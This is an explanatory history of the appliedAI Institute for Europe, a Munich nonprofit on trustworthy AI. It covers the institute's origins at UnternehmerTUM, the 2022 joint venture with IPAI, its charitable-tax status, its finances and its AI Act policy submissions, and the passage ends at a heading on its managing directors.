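# appliedAI Institute for Europe: how a Munich AI initiative created its nonprofit arm

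## The appliedAI Initiative at UnternehmerTUM, 2017 to 2021

The appliedAI Institute for Europe gGmbH is a nonprofit company in Munich and Heilbronn that teaches, does research and gives advice on trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI). It dates from 2022 and is a subsidiary of the appliedAI Initiative, according to *appliedAI Institute for Europe*, a profile on the website of EuroSciPy, a European scientific computing conference. The initiative began in 2017 as a programme to help companies use AI, inside UnternehmerTUM, a centre for innovation and business creation linked to the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Several of the institute's current courses and tools come from the initiative's work before 2022.

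A GmbH is a German limited liability company. A gGmbH is a GmbH whose purposes the tax office recognises as charitable, and it must spend its money on those purposes. The "g" is optional, so a company without it may still be charitable, as UnternehmerTUM's parent company is.

### UnternehmerTUM and its companies

The name UnternehmerTUM is a pun on "Unternehmertum", the German word for entrepreneurship, whose last three letters are the university's initials. The entrepreneur Susanne Klatten founded the centre in 2002. It started as an "An-Institut", an institute attached to a German university but legally separate from it. UnternehmerTUM lists Klatten as a shareholder and chair of the supervisory board, and the university's president also sits on that board. By 2022 more than 5,000 people a year were taking part in the centre's seminars, lectures and programmes, according to its management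 report for that year, *Lagebericht zum 31.12.2022*.

Of the several companies that share the UnternehmerTUM name, the parent, UnternehmerTUM GmbH, is the charitable one. Its purposes are education, vocational training, science and research, and it runs the courses for students, researchers and founders. It and the university each own half of a second charitable company, TUM Venture Labs Management gGmbH, which supports start-ups that come out of university research. Elsewhere in the group, UnternehmerTUM Venture Capital Partners GmbH invests in young technology firms, UnternehmerTUM MakerSpace GmbH runs a workshop for prototypes, and Munich Urban Colab GmbH is a joint venture with the city.

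The most relevant subsidiary is UnternehmerTUM Projekt GmbH, which Andreas Liebl was managing while he built up the appliedAI Initiative. The charitable parent has owned all of it since January 2010. According to Deloitte's audit of the parent for 2024, *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses und des Lageberichts*, the subsidiary's purpose is mainly coaching, consulting and training for business founders and for companies that want to manage innovation better. In practice, it helps established companies find and build new lines of business. This commercial work is consistent with an entry in the parent's accounts showing that shareholder contributions to finance UnternehmerTUM Projekt GmbH came without a donation receipt, while other contributions in the same table came with one.

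Liebl's post suggests that appliedAI belonged to the consulting company, but the accounts for 2022 leave this less clear. According to UnternehmerTUM, appliedAI was a department of the charitable parent until 30 June 2022. The notes to the accounts list an average of 28.75 appliedAI staff over that year, out of 179 in the whole company. If the department was empty after June, it must have had nearly sixty people before. But REVISA Andresen's *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2022*, the audit report on the commercial company that then took over the work, traces the business called "appliedAI", with its customers, to UnternehmerTUM Projekt GmbH.

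Both accounts could be right. The parent may have employed the people while UnternehmerTUM Projekt GmbH held the customer contracts, or the group may have moved the department through UnternehmerTUM Projekt GmbH before spinning it off. UnternehmerTUM's management report mentions a payment of about 1,000 euros into UnternehmerTUM Projekt GmbH in connection with appliedAI, giving as the reason that this company holds the stake in the new firm, although the department had belonged to the parent. In any case, Liebl was a managing director of both companies until August 2022, so the boundary may not have mattered much from day to day to the people running the programme, though it did affect what the programme could call itself.

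### Two launches

UnternehmerTUM made the programme public in two steps. It first announced the programme under the name "Applied.AI", most likely in late 2017, with the American chip maker NVIDIA as strategic partner. *UnternehmerTUM launches Applied AI initiative*, a report on the city's start-up news site, Munich Startup, is undated, but appliedAI gives 2017 as its founding year. When the second launch came in April 2018, Munich Startup's *Artificial intelligence is the key to our future viability* placed the first announcement "a few months" earlier.

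At that stage, the initiative planned to train students and employees and develop uses for AI, for example in robotics and cars. Munich Startup named ten companies that had already signed up: the insurers Allianz and Munich Re, the manufacturers BMW, Siemens, Infineon, Linde and Wacker Chemie, the software company SAP, the security-technology firm Giesecke & Devrient, and Porsche Consulting. Liebl expected around 3,000 participants in the first year. The report also cited an estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.4 percent a year, from a McKinsey study Liebl had worked on.

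On 11 April 2018 UnternehmerTUM presented the programme again, at a press conference and under the name appliedAI. The initiative now had 26 partners. UnternehmerTUM (2018) named Google, NVIDIA, Allianz, Linde, Porsche Consulting, SAP and Siemens among them, and a group photograph from the event also shows people from Infineon, Munich Re, Wacker, the trading group BayWa and the toolmaker Hoffmann Group. Franz Josef Pschierer, then Bavaria's economics minister, attended in support and spoke of staying one step ahead of international competition. The initiative also included selected start-ups and more than 100 students, and UnternehmerTUM already called it one of the biggest in Europe for applied AI.

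According to Munich Startup, companies that joined got training for their employees, easy access to the technology, help with building prototypes quickly, and the chance to exchange experience with one another. The initiative's physical centre was a laboratory in Garching, north of Munich, where UnternehmerTUM has its seat. There UnternehmerTUM provided up-to-date hardware, on-site experts, and advice on how to develop an AI system and where to use it. The laboratory was open to "all interested parties", which in principle included companies that had not joined.

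Among the partners, NVIDIA supplied hardware and its knowledge of graphics processors, the chips on which most machine learning runs. Porsche Consulting, the carmaker's management consultancy, provided consultants. In a press release on the day of the launch, Porsche (2018) said that the consultancy was expanding its own analytics and AI services, and that its chairman, Eberhard Weiblen, planned to use the experience from the partnership in consulting projects for clients. The uses it had in mind included predictive maintenance for factories and automated office work.

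### Liebl and the case for learning together

Liebl came to UnternehmerTUM from consulting, having spent five years at McKinsey. He also took a doctorate at TUM's chair of entrepreneurship, for which he followed 120 start-ups for a year and studied their culture and identity. In an interview that UnternehmerTUM (2018) published in May, he argued that the initiative was necessary because Germany had plenty of AI research but a gap between that research and its use. "You don't have a competitive advantage just by doing research," he said. In his view, the advantage went to the country that got the newest technology into products fastest.

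The initiative's later texts explain more clearly why Allianz and Siemens would work on AI together. appliedAI describes its "still valid basic idea" as the view that European companies can stay competitive only through collaboration and open exchange, because companies that learn from one another bring AI into use more cheaply, more quickly and at higher quality. It adds that sharing knowledge keeps appliedAI from becoming a bottleneck. A team of a few dozen people cannot advise every company in Germany one at a time, but it can put a company that has just run into a problem in touch with one that has solved it. This depends on companies having similar problems, and appliedAI's press release on the partner programme, *Vom KI-Hype in die Realität* (2023), says that many of the hurdles they face are alike.

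The premise probably holds better for some hurdles than for others. An insurer and a chemicals company lose nothing by discussing how to choose a first project or train their managers, but two companies in the same market have more reason not to share a model that works. The public evidence that the exchange sped things up is testimony from participants. Rainer Hoffmann, chief data officer of the energy company EnBW, a partner since 2018, said in the same press release that EnBW had learned an enormous amount from the other partners, and that by 2023 newer ones were coming to EnBW for advice. His account fits the mechanism Liebl had in mind, but it comes from a satisfied partner in the initiative's own publicity and offers no comparison with companies that worked alone.

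Liebl also wanted the initiative to have a public role from the beginning. In the 2018 interview he predicted that automation would leave a few people working and earning a lot while many worked and earned little, and said that society would have to find new models early on to keep the gap from growing. He said the initiative should promote the "urgently needed political and social debate on AI" and explain the technology to people who did not understand what it meant.

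### Growth, free courses and a count of 40,000

The number of partners roughly doubled. When Anja Karliczek, then Germany's minister for education and research, visited UnternehmerTUM, TUM reported that the initiative had 50 member companies and called it "the leading non-profit initiative for AI applications in Europe". Knowledge4Innovation's *Andreas Liebl*, a biography of Liebl from the same period, also gives 50 partners and describes the initiative's work as answering companies' organisational, technological and strategic questions about AI.

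Much of appliedAI's other work was open to anyone. Each year the team published a map of German AI start-ups, sorted by industry, technology and other criteria, so that established companies and policy makers could see who was working on what and whom to contact. The fourth edition appeared in March 2021. According to UnternehmerTUM's news archive, appliedAI released a free online course on AI in business in November 2020 and began offering free training for small and medium-sized companies in January 2022 through a programme called Zukunftszentrum Süd. appliedAI lists further free offers from its first five years, including introductory courses for individuals, a short course on responsible and ethical use, and a library of examples of how businesses use AI. The start-up map, the library and most of the courses later moved to the institute.

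In November 2022, on the initiative's fifth anniversary, Liebl said that it had given AI training to more than 40,000 people since its start and had helped hundreds of companies put the technology into practice (Bruckschlögl, 2022, *AppliedAI celebrates five years of existence*). This is the initiative's own count, and it includes a few months after the initiative left UnternehmerTUM. It averages 8,000 people a year, well above the 3,000 that Liebl had expected for the first year. The initiative published no breakdown with the figure, which may count someone who clicked through an introductory online course the same as an engineer who spent weeks in the Garching laboratory. Because free courses were open to everyone, people who took only an introductory course could easily make up most of the total, so the figure is better evidence of how many people the initiative reached than of how much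 they learned.

### How the partners paid

Google is the only partner whose contribution has a public value. On 16 February 2018, Google and TUM announced a long-term research partnership, according to PR Newswire's *Google to Invest in Science "Made in Germany"* (2018). In its version of the release, TUM reported that Google's Munich office would also contribute around 250,000 euros to the appliedAI Initiative over three years, or about 83,000 euros a year, partly as money and partly as materials and staff. Multiplying the sum by 26 or by 50 to estimate what all partners gave would be rash, because a technology company that hoped to see its tools in use had different reasons to contribute than an insurer that wanted advice.

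The funding sources are clearer for the charitable parent as a whole. UnternehmerTUM financed itself through donations, sponsorship, cooperation with outside partners and public grants. In 2021 it received 7.3 million euros in donations and 10.0 million in sales revenue. It also booked about 269,000 euros in income taxes for that year, a sign that some of its work was taxable business, since German law exempts a charitable company's core work from corporation tax. The accounts do not show how much of that business was appliedAI's.

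appliedAI also earned fees from training. In a notice to doctoral candidates, *Applied AI Seminars*, TUM offered places in two appliedAI seminars, on AI strategy and on managing AI projects, at "significant price reductions", so other participants evidently paid more. Public money funded work for smaller firms. For 2022, the Bundestag lobby register (2023), in which organisations that lobby the German parliament disclose their finances, lists a grant to UnternehmerTUM of 450,001 to 460,000 euros from Bavaria's digital ministry for regional AI centres. It also lists a grant of 180,001 to 190,000 euros from the federal labour ministry to help small companies and their employees try out technologies such as AI.

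At the 2018 press conference, UnternehmerTUM described the initiative as an "open, non-profit and neutral platform". "Non-profit" was accurate in that the department was part of a charitable company. Whether the platform was neutral is harder to judge. It was open to rivals and not tied to a single supplier, but some partners had commercial interests in the others. Google and NVIDIA, which helped to equip it, also had products to sell to the other partners, and Porsche Consulting had joined partly to advise its own clients. The same team offered free courses to the public and worked for companies that expected a return on their membership. UnternehmerTUM's accounts report donations, sales and grants for the whole company and do not show separately what the appliedAI partners paid or how their money was spent.

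## The division of 2022: a joint venture and a nonprofit subsidiary

In the summer of 2022, the appliedAI Initiative changed from a programme inside UnternehmerTUM into a company with two shareholders, appliedAI Initiative GmbH. That company owns the nonprofit institute. The main legal steps for both took place between 13 June and 5 August.

### The joint venture with IPAI

According to appliedAI, UnternehmerTUM's partner was the Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence (IPAI), an AI campus and company network in Heilbronn that dates from 2021. But in November 2022, Bruckschlögl described the initiative as a joint venture between UnternehmerTUM and the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, the charitable foundation of the retailer that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Bruckschlögl mentioned IPAI only in a quotation from Liebl about a "planned collaboration".

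UnternehmerTUM Projekt GmbH, the consulting company that Liebl used to manage, and IPAI Management GmbH, based in Neckarsulm, just outside Heilbronn, each hold half of the commercial company's share capital of 50,200 euros, according to a legal annex to REVISA Andresen's audit for 2025. The management report for 2024, in REVISA Andresen's audit of that year, also lists the two as equal shareholders. IPAI is therefore the legal partner. The foundation may still have supplied the money, since Schwarz's retail group also has its headquarters in Neckarsulm, but the auditors do not name the owners of IPAI Management GmbH.

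The partners used an existing company for the venture, UnternehmerTUM Solutions GmbH, which had a share capital of 25,000 euros. On 18 July 2022 its shareholders renamed it appliedAI Initiative GmbH and gave it a new purpose. At meetings on 18 and 21 July, they raised the capital by 100 euros and by 25,100 euros. Judging by the final stakes, the 100 euros in new shares went to UnternehmerTUM Projekt GmbH and the 25,100 euros to IPAI.

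Each side contributed far more than these nominal sums. UnternehmerTUM Projekt GmbH transferred the business unit "appliedAI", which an appraisal had valued at 25 million euros, and IPAI Management GmbH paid in 25 million euros in cash. The equal split therefore rested on the appraisal. In its own books, the commercial company recorded goodwill of only about 150,000 euros for the business it received. The appraisal could still be right, because it estimates what the business is worth to an investor, while a company's books can carry a transferred business at much less. Almost all the money the new company could spend came from the Heilbronn side. The company's bank balance rose from 321,000 euros at the start of 2022 to 23.7 million at the end.

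In the same article, Liebl said that, with IPAI, appliedAI was aiming for "a tenfold increase in our previous output" over the coming years, so that thousands of companies across Europe could use AI.

### When the institute began

The institute's articles of association are slightly older than the joint venture. They date from 13 June 2022, according to the institute's audit report, REVISA Andresen's *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2025*. The Munich tax office approved the articles on 20 June, and the institute signed a service contract with its parent on 5 August. In June the parent was still called UnternehmerTUM Solutions GmbH, and IPAI did not yet hold a share in it. UnternehmerTUM and IPAI had most likely agreed on the whole structure beforehand, since the dates are so close together.

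It is less certain that the June articles are the founding deed. The auditors do not call them that, and a company can replace its articles at any time. The commercial company carries its shares in the institute at 28,798.65 euros, about 3,800 more than their nominal value. The difference could be notary and registration fees for a new company, or the premium on a ready-made one, which German founders sometimes buy to save time. A GmbH becomes a legal person only when it is entered in the commercial register. The audit report gives the institute's number in the Munich register, HRB 277168, but not the date of entry. June 2022 is therefore the best date for the institute's start as a charity, though the company could have become a legal person somewhat earlier or later.

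### Subsidiary or spin-off

"Subsidiary" describes the institute more exactly than the common label "spin-off", because appliedAI Initiative GmbH holds its entire share capital of 25,000 euros. A spin-off normally leaves its old owner, or at least gains new ones. The commercial business was the part that moved out in 2022, when UnternehmerTUM Projekt GmbH transferred it to the joint venture. The auditors describe that transfer with the German term "ausgegliedert" (hived off).

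The chain of ownership is unusual. On the Munich side, it starts with the charitable UnternehmerTUM GmbH, passes through two consulting businesses, UnternehmerTUM Projekt GmbH and appliedAI Initiative GmbH, and ends with the charitable institute. German tax law provides most of the protection that the institute's charitable money needs from the companies above it.

### The rules for a charitable company

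Under section 60a of the Fiscal Code (Abgabenordnung), Germany's general tax statute, the tax office decides whether a company's articles meet the conditions for charitable status. The ruling of 20 June 2022 covered sections 51, 59, 60 and 61. Among other things, these require the articles to state the charitable purpose precisely and to commit the company's assets to charitable purposes if it closes. Such a ruling lets a new charity issue donation receipts before it has completed its first tax year.

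A ruling on the articles does not cover how the company behaves, which the tax office checks afterwards from the accounts and tax returns. On 10 September 2025 it issued a notice exempting the institute from corporation tax and trade tax for 2023, the most recent year for which the auditors, writing in April 2026, mention such a notice. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the institute's own entry in the Bundestag register, lists it as an organisation with recognised charitable status.

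Section 55(1) no. 5 requires a charitable company to spend its money promptly, generally by the end of the second year after the year in which it arrives. At the end of 2025 the institute held 1.53 million euros in unspent donations and programme funds, up from 0.48 million a year before. Most of this must have come in during 2025, so the institute has until the end of 2027 to spend it. The institute counts donations as income only when it spends them, so its charitable work breaks even every year by design, and a result of zero does not indicate financial trouble.

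In 2025 the institute also ran a taxable side business for the first time. The business brought in about 78,000 euros and made a profit of 17,446 euros after 8,378 euros of tax, the first profit the institute has reported.

For an institute with a commercial owner, the most important rules concern payments to shareholders. Section 55(1) no. 1 ties a charitable company's money to its purposes and bars its shareholders from receiving a share of profits or any other benefits as shareholders. Number 2 limits what they get back if the company closes to the capital they paid in and the value of any assets they contributed. Number 3 forbids disproportionately high payments to anyone. The parent therefore cannot use the institute's donations to cover its own losses, and its stake can hardly ever be worth more to it than the 25,000 euros of share capital. The parent does sell services to the institute,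 which the rules allow at a reasonable price.

### What the commercial company does

The commercial company's purpose is to provide products and services that help business and society use AI. In practice, it sells advice, projects and training to companies and public bodies. It has no research and development department, and its management says new ideas come mainly from work with partners and customers. The institute's purpose is charitable education and research, and it publishes courses and tools that anyone can use.

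The boundary is less clear in training, which both companies offer, and in trustworthy AI. The commercial company sees a growing market in "responsible AI", from courses to rules for how a whole company manages its AI systems. Under its articles of association, the institute is to offer free tools on ethical use and on compliance with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. A company that starts with one of these tools could easily end up buying advice from the institute's parent. This need not be improper, since the tools are also free to those who never buy anything, but the parent has a commercial interest in what the institute gives away.

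The audit reports do not list which employees or programmes went to each company in 2022. Because the whole business unit passed to the commercial company on 30 June, the start-up map, the library of use cases and most of the free courses probably reached the institute through its parent. In 2025 the institute averaged 35 employees and the commercial company 83.

The commercial company's accounts show fast growth in sales and heavy losses. In 2022 it earned 4.6 million euros in revenue and lost 0.9 million, though it had the appliedAI business for only half of that year. The figures for the next three years come from the 2024 and 2025 audits and from REVISA Andresen's *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2023*.

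| appliedAI Initiative GmbH (money in million euros) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.11 | 8.78 | 10.12 |
| Part of revenue billed to the institute | 1.24 | 1.16 | 0.43 |
| Grants, mainly from Bavaria | 3.64 | 2.31 | 0.92 |
| Loss for the year | 5.43 | 8.83 | 2.95 |
| Cash at year-end | 18.01 | 6.88 | 4.79 |
| Average number of employees | 94 | 122 | 83 |

The worst year was 2024. According to the management report in REVISA Andresen's audit, the company hired many people in the first half of the year for projects it expected to win. Customers then cancelled or postponed some of them and wanted less AI engineering than the company had planned for. From the third quarter, the company cut staff and shifted its business from engineering towards advice. In April 2025 its managers called the financial situation "tense" (angespannt).

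With the cuts, the loss shrank by 67 percent in 2025, more than the roughly 56 percent the managers had forecast. Revenue from outside customers, which excludes the charges to the institute, rose by about 27 percent that year, from 7.6 to 9.7 million euros, faster than total revenue. For 2026 the managers expect roughly 40 percent more revenue and a profit of about 47,000 euros, which would be the first since the joint venture began. By the end of 2025 the accumulated losses had reached 18.1 million euros, nearly three quarters of what IPAI had paid in. The remaining cash would last through another year like 2025 but not one like 2024.

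The group's commercial company also receives substantial grants. In 2023 it received more than half as much in grants as in revenue. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) for the company lists a grant of about 3.6 million euros from Bavaria's digital ministry in 2025 for KI Transfer Plus, a project that helps medium-sized companies introduce AI. The audited accounts show only 0.92 million euros in grants for that year. Late payments can't explain the whole gap, because the company was waiting for just 1.3 million euros in grants at the end of 2024. The register entry may give a total for several years, or it may repeat an older figure, since the grants for 2023 came to a similar sum. The audited figure is the better measure of grant income in 2025.

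### The service contract and its cost

Under the contract of 5 August 2022, the commercial company provides the institute with personnel management, finance, operations, events, marketing and communication, strategy and other basic services. This makes sense for a small charity, which avoids building departments that its parent already has. It also makes the institute a customer of its owner, and at first an important one. In 2023 the commercial company billed the institute 1.24 million euros before value-added tax, a fifth of the company's revenue.

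The two companies' accounts give different costs for 2025. REVISA Andresen audited both and signed the reports within a week of each other. The report on the commercial company lists charges of 433,000 euros before value-added tax, which would be about 515,000 euros with tax at the standard rate of 19 percent. The report on the institute lists them as 279,000 euros including tax.

The two figures probably differ because of bookkeeping. The 279,000 euros are the institute's total expense for purchased goods and services, which the auditors seem to have treated as the parent's charges. The institute also reported 352,000 euros for outside services and 309,000 for external providers under other expenses, and these amounts may well include the rest of the parent's bills. The commercial company's figure is probably more reliable because it records what the company invoiced to the institute.

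The same problem affects 2024. The institute's accounts show 815,000 euros for purchased services, but its parent, the commercial company, billed it 1.16 million euros that year, or nearly 1.4 million with tax at the standard rate. Even if all 815,000 euros went to the parent, the institute must have booked several hundred thousand euros of the charges elsewhere in its accounts. On the commercial company's figures, the charges before tax were about a fifth of the institute's total expenses in 2024 and 7 or 8 percent in 2025.

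The companies revised parts of the contract from 1 January 2024, but the revision alone doesn't explain the fall. The charges dropped by only 6 percent in 2024 and then by 63 percent in 2025, the year after the commercial company began cutting staff. In the same year, the institute's personnel costs rose by 389,000 euros, with about the same number of employees. The institute may have started doing some of the work itself, or it may have bought less.

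It is hard to tell from outside whether the price was fair. The auditors found no breach of law or of the articles by the institute's managing directors, and they checked with particular care whether its accounts included all claims and debts between the two companies. They did not publish a comparison with market prices. The tax exemption for 2023 is somewhat reassuring because that was the most expensive of the three years, but the tax office may not have examined the contract closely. Liebl is a managing director of both companies, and both allow their directors to make contracts in which they also represent the other side, which German law otherwise restricts. He could therefore have signed the contract for both.

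The institute may also depend on its parent for office space. In 2025 it spent 45,000 euros on premises for 35 employees, while the parent spent 1.5 million for 83. At the parent's cost per employee, the institute would have spent over 600,000 euros. Remote work or cheaper rooms could explain part of the difference, but the institute probably also uses some space that someone else pays for.

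## What the institute says it is for, from the 2022 articles to 2026

The only binding statement of the institute's purpose is a clause in its articles of association of 13 June 2022, which REVISA Andresen reproduced in the audit report for 2025. The managers can change the mission statement on the website at any time.

### The purpose clause

The clause commits the institute to promoting science and research as well as education and vocational training, including help for students. This wording follows the Fiscal Code's list of charitable purposes almost exactly, so the founders probably chose it with the tax office in mind. Their own aims are clearer in the preceding sentences, which give the institute the task of building AI skills, speeding up the use of AI and supporting innovation. Faster use of AI is not on the tax law's list, so the institute has to pursue it through teaching and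 research.

The clause lists six means, "in particular", which leaves room for others:

- training courses, workshops, conferences and other events
- public course material and other content that builds knowledge in German and European business
- libraries, examples, publications and articles
- demonstration spaces and worked examples, where people can see good practice and examine AI critically
- tools and illustrative examples
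- scholarships, prizes and similar support for students and exceptional AI talents

The item on tools is the most detailed. It covers ways to find uses for AI, aids for ethical and trustworthy use, open-source software, technical handbooks for engineers, and help in complying with rules such as the AI Act. In June 2022 the AI Act was still a proposal, and its content could still change a great deal. The European Commission had presented it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states were working out their positions. The final regulation dates from 13 June 2024, exactly two years after the articles.

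The clause uses "trustworthy", later the institute's main theme, only once, in the item on ethical use. It does not mention public authorities.

### From "ecosystem" to "competence partner"

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Press- & Brand Hub* contains an early description of the institute, written as a standard paragraph for journalists. It must date from 2023 or later, because it names Frauke Goll as one of the two heads and the institute announced her arrival that year. In it, the institute says it aims to strengthen "the European AI ecosystem" through research, knowledge, trustworthy tools and educational events, and invites companies, organisations, start-ups and AI enthusiasts to use what it offers. The institute still printed a version of this paragraph at the end of its position papers in 2025.

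Goll gave the institute a more definite role in her foreword to its strategy document, *Compass 2025* (2025). There the institute's vision is to become Europe's "open-access accelerator for trustworthy AI", where professionals find free knowledge, tools and contacts. Much of the document uses nautical language, such as "Europe's first port of call for adventures in AI", but it also sets out a fairly concrete programme. The four topics for 2025 were regulation and governance, skills, the development and adoption of AI, and AI for social, public and ecological ends. Goll also wanted to build "digital and technical sovereignty", meaning less dependence on technology from elsewhere.

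By 2026 the accelerator had become a "competence partner". According to the institute's *About us*, its purpose is to equip people, organisations and "public systems" to develop and govern AI responsibly. Its vision is to connect research, regulation and practice, and its mission is to work with public institutions, businesses and civil society to make trustworthy AI part of what they do. The four pillars are building measurable skills, speeding up practical use, providing open tools and frameworks, and increasing the capacity for innovation. The last two overlap heavily, since the institute plans to increase innovation mainly by publishing free resources.

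Skills, practical use and open resources appear in all these texts, from the articles to the website. Public institutions, governance and sovereignty came later. All three were in the compass by 2025, and in 2026 the institute added the first two to its short statements of purpose and mission. The change of label from accelerator to partner may also reflect a change in the work. An accelerator with open access can publish a course for anyone to take, but a partner has to work with particular organisations, as the institute began to do in 2025 in a project for Bavaria's digital ministry.

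### What "trustworthy AI" means

For the institute, trustworthy AI is mostly about how people develop and use AI, and whether they do so within European law. In its compass, the institute gives fairness, transparency, robustness, accountability and inclusivity as examples of its principles, and promises an approach that combines ethical, legal and technical aspects. This is close to the definition published in 2019 by a European Commission expert group, under which trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The expert group also required human oversight and privacy, which the institute's examples don't include.

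The principles include no thresholds or tests, so much of their practical content comes from the AI Act. In *Wegweiser KI* (2025), the institute's paper for the incoming German government, Fetic and Goll explain that the act bans unacceptable practices such as social scoring and sets quality and safety requirements for high-risk products. They argue that neither deregulation nor rigid rules will produce a successful AI strategy.

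The institute also holds that innovation and fundamental rights strengthen each other because, according to its press description, trustworthy AI increases confidence, which speeds up adoption. This is plausible for a hospital that hesitates to buy a system it cannot check, but less so for a start-up that has willing customers and no money for compliance. The institute seems to recognize this, since it has requested relief for small firms.

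The institute says little about risks from the most advanced models, and neither its purpose clause nor its 2026 mission mentions them. It addressed them most directly in a comment on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build their products. The third draft of the code appeared on 11 March 2025, with comments due by 30 March, according to *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from the European consumer organisation BEUC.

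In *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe objected that the draft code ranked "so-called 'existential' risks" above risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. It called this "an unacceptable deviation from the expectations of lawmakers". Its legal argument was good, since the AI Act exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and the draft listed risks to these only "for potential consideration". But the risks the draft put first were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. Most of these could harm public health or safety long before they threatened human survival, so the two groups of risks are less distinct than the institute suggested.

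The rest of the comment is mainly about how European firms could safely depend on advanced models, and less about what those models might do. Under the draft, model providers would send their risk documentation only to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, so small companies that built on a model could not see how its provider had judged the risks. The institute also wanted these companies to get information about a model's architecture, data management and energy use. It doubted that the safety rules were as "newcomer friendly" as the drafters claimed, because European model makers would still need a lot of money and staff to follow them.

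### The AI Act guide and other free tools

The institute's practical guide to the AI Act, a good example of its open work, is free to read on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Legal notice*, the guide offers "tools, practices, and mappings" based on the institute's reading of the act. The mappings most likely connect legal requirements with engineering steps that help to meet them. The guide also lists tools made by others, which the institute does not endorse. Because the guide is on GitHub, its main readers are probably people who build AI systems, though compliance staff could use it too.

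The guide fits the purpose clause because it helps with the AI Act and gives technical support to engineers. It also fits the later mission of connecting regulation with practice. The institute warns that the guide is not legal advice and that following it does not guarantee compliance. A small company could use it to prepare, but would still need someone to judge its particular system. The institute also has a separate "Compliance Journey" that leads organisations at an earlier stage through the basic process.

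Some of the institute's other tools fit the purpose clause better than they fit the mission. According to the compass, its most popular project on GitHub is Tianshou, a library for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Tianshou had about 8,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, and about 10,000 downloads. The institute's online courses had just over 2,300 participants. Tianshou began at Tsinghua University in Beijing before the institute existed, so the institute can take credit for only part of its popularity. Open-source software is clearly within the purpose clause, but a general library makes AI easier to develop whether or not the result is trustworthy.

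### Policy work

The institute has advised lawmakers for years, although its purpose clause does not mention this work. It published a position paper on the AI Act in 2023 and a study of how Germany should enforce the act in 2024. According to the Bundestag's lobby register, the institute first registered on 5 June 2025, while the commercial company had been registered since 16 November 2022.

For 2024, the institute declared no spending or staff time on lobbying. For 2025, it declared one full-time position and spending of 100,001 to 110,000 euros, less than 2 percent of its expenses that year. The zero for 2024 is compatible with the study, because the register covers contact with the Bundestag and the federal government, and a publication for general readers does not necessarily count as such contact. The register listed four people as lobbyists for the institute in October 2025 and six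 in July 2026.

The institute also rewrote its description of this work. In its October 2025 entry in the Lobbyregister, it stated that it aimed to help shape innovation policy and promote trustworthy development and use of AI. In the July 2026 entry, it added digital policy and the trustworthy regulation of AI. It also added promoting science and research and offering free education to the ways it pursues these aims, which already included position papers and meetings with politicians. The addition of these methods may have a legal reason. A German charity may try to influence politics only to further its charitable purposes, and the new text ties the lobbying to the purposes in the institute's articles.

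According to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2026), the July 2026 entry lists three submissions on the AI Act, with their dates, lengths and recipients but no titles. The institute sent members of the Bundestag three pages on 13 March 2025 and ten pages on 25 March. On 3 July it sent fifteen pages to members, parliamentary groups, committees and four federal ministries. The October 2025 entry did not yet list this last submission.

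The ten-page submission is most likely *Wegweiser KI*, which matches it in length, date and audience. In it, the institute asked the new government to pass the German law implementing the AI Act quickly and to support organisations that lacked the means to comply. It wanted more training, and it wanted the state to give small companies easier access to existing supercomputers before building new ones. It also asked for public contracts that start-ups could win and a programme to fund social and ecological uses of AI.

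The fifteen-page submission may be a version of the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *How can AI regulatory sandboxes realise their potential under the AI Act?*, a policy brief from the same year, though the English edition is longer. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting where companies can test new AI systems with the authorities. The institute argued that the greater value of sandboxes lay in what regulators could learn from them, and that treating them mainly as a way to speed up compliance was a misconception.

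The institute's requests became more detailed in 2026. On 23 March, Lajla Fetic, its head of public interest and policy, appeared as an expert at a Bundestag hearing on the implementing law. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Fetic (2026) expected at least a hundred German authorities to supervise AI under the bill, while Spain and Poland had each named one. She asked for more staff and money for the Federal Network Agency to coordinate them, and for a formal procedure to settle disagreements. She wanted each sandbox to have one lead authority and to allow real testing as well as legal advice. She also asked for more help for small companies and public bodies, and for a first review after twelve months instead of three years.

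One of Fetic's recommendations would benefit the institute directly. She proposed expanding existing support services such as the Bavarian AI innovation accelerator (Bayerischer KI-Innovationsbeschleuniger). The institute had received about 1.1 million euros from Bavaria for this project in 2025, so it is not a neutral judge of whether the project should grow. According to *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), a statement from the digital industry association Bitkom, the Bundestag planned to pass the law on 11 June 2026, with the Federal Network Agency as the central body in a network of authorities.

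In Brussels, the institute commented on the "AI omnibus", a package of changes to the AI Act that became law as a regulation of 8 July 2026. In *Input on the AI Omnibus*, Klein, Niemeyer and Deo (2026), writing with two colleagues, asked for later deadlines because technical standards, official guidance and many national authorities were not ready. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring would apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. They also asked for larger reforms to wait for a proper review, and for relief for small companies to cover small public bodies and firms that only use AI.

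Later deadlines would help companies that could not yet know exactly what the law required, but people assessed by high-risk systems would wait longer for the law's protection. The institute's proposal would require providers that consider their system exempt from the high-risk rules to explain that decision to prospective customers instead of registering the system in an EU database. This would give buyers more useful information but leave the public with less.

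Most surprisingly, Klein and colleagues supported dropping the act's requirement that companies make sure their staff knew enough about AI, or at least the fines for neglecting it. They argued that the requirement had created "a partially fraudulent market of overpriced education offerings" and that companies would learn more if they did so for their own benefit. The institute itself teaches AI literacy, and its parent sells AI training and could have gained from the requirement, so the institute was arguing against its owner's likely commercial interest.

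## Who has led the institute and who has paid for it, 2022 to 2026

### The managing directors

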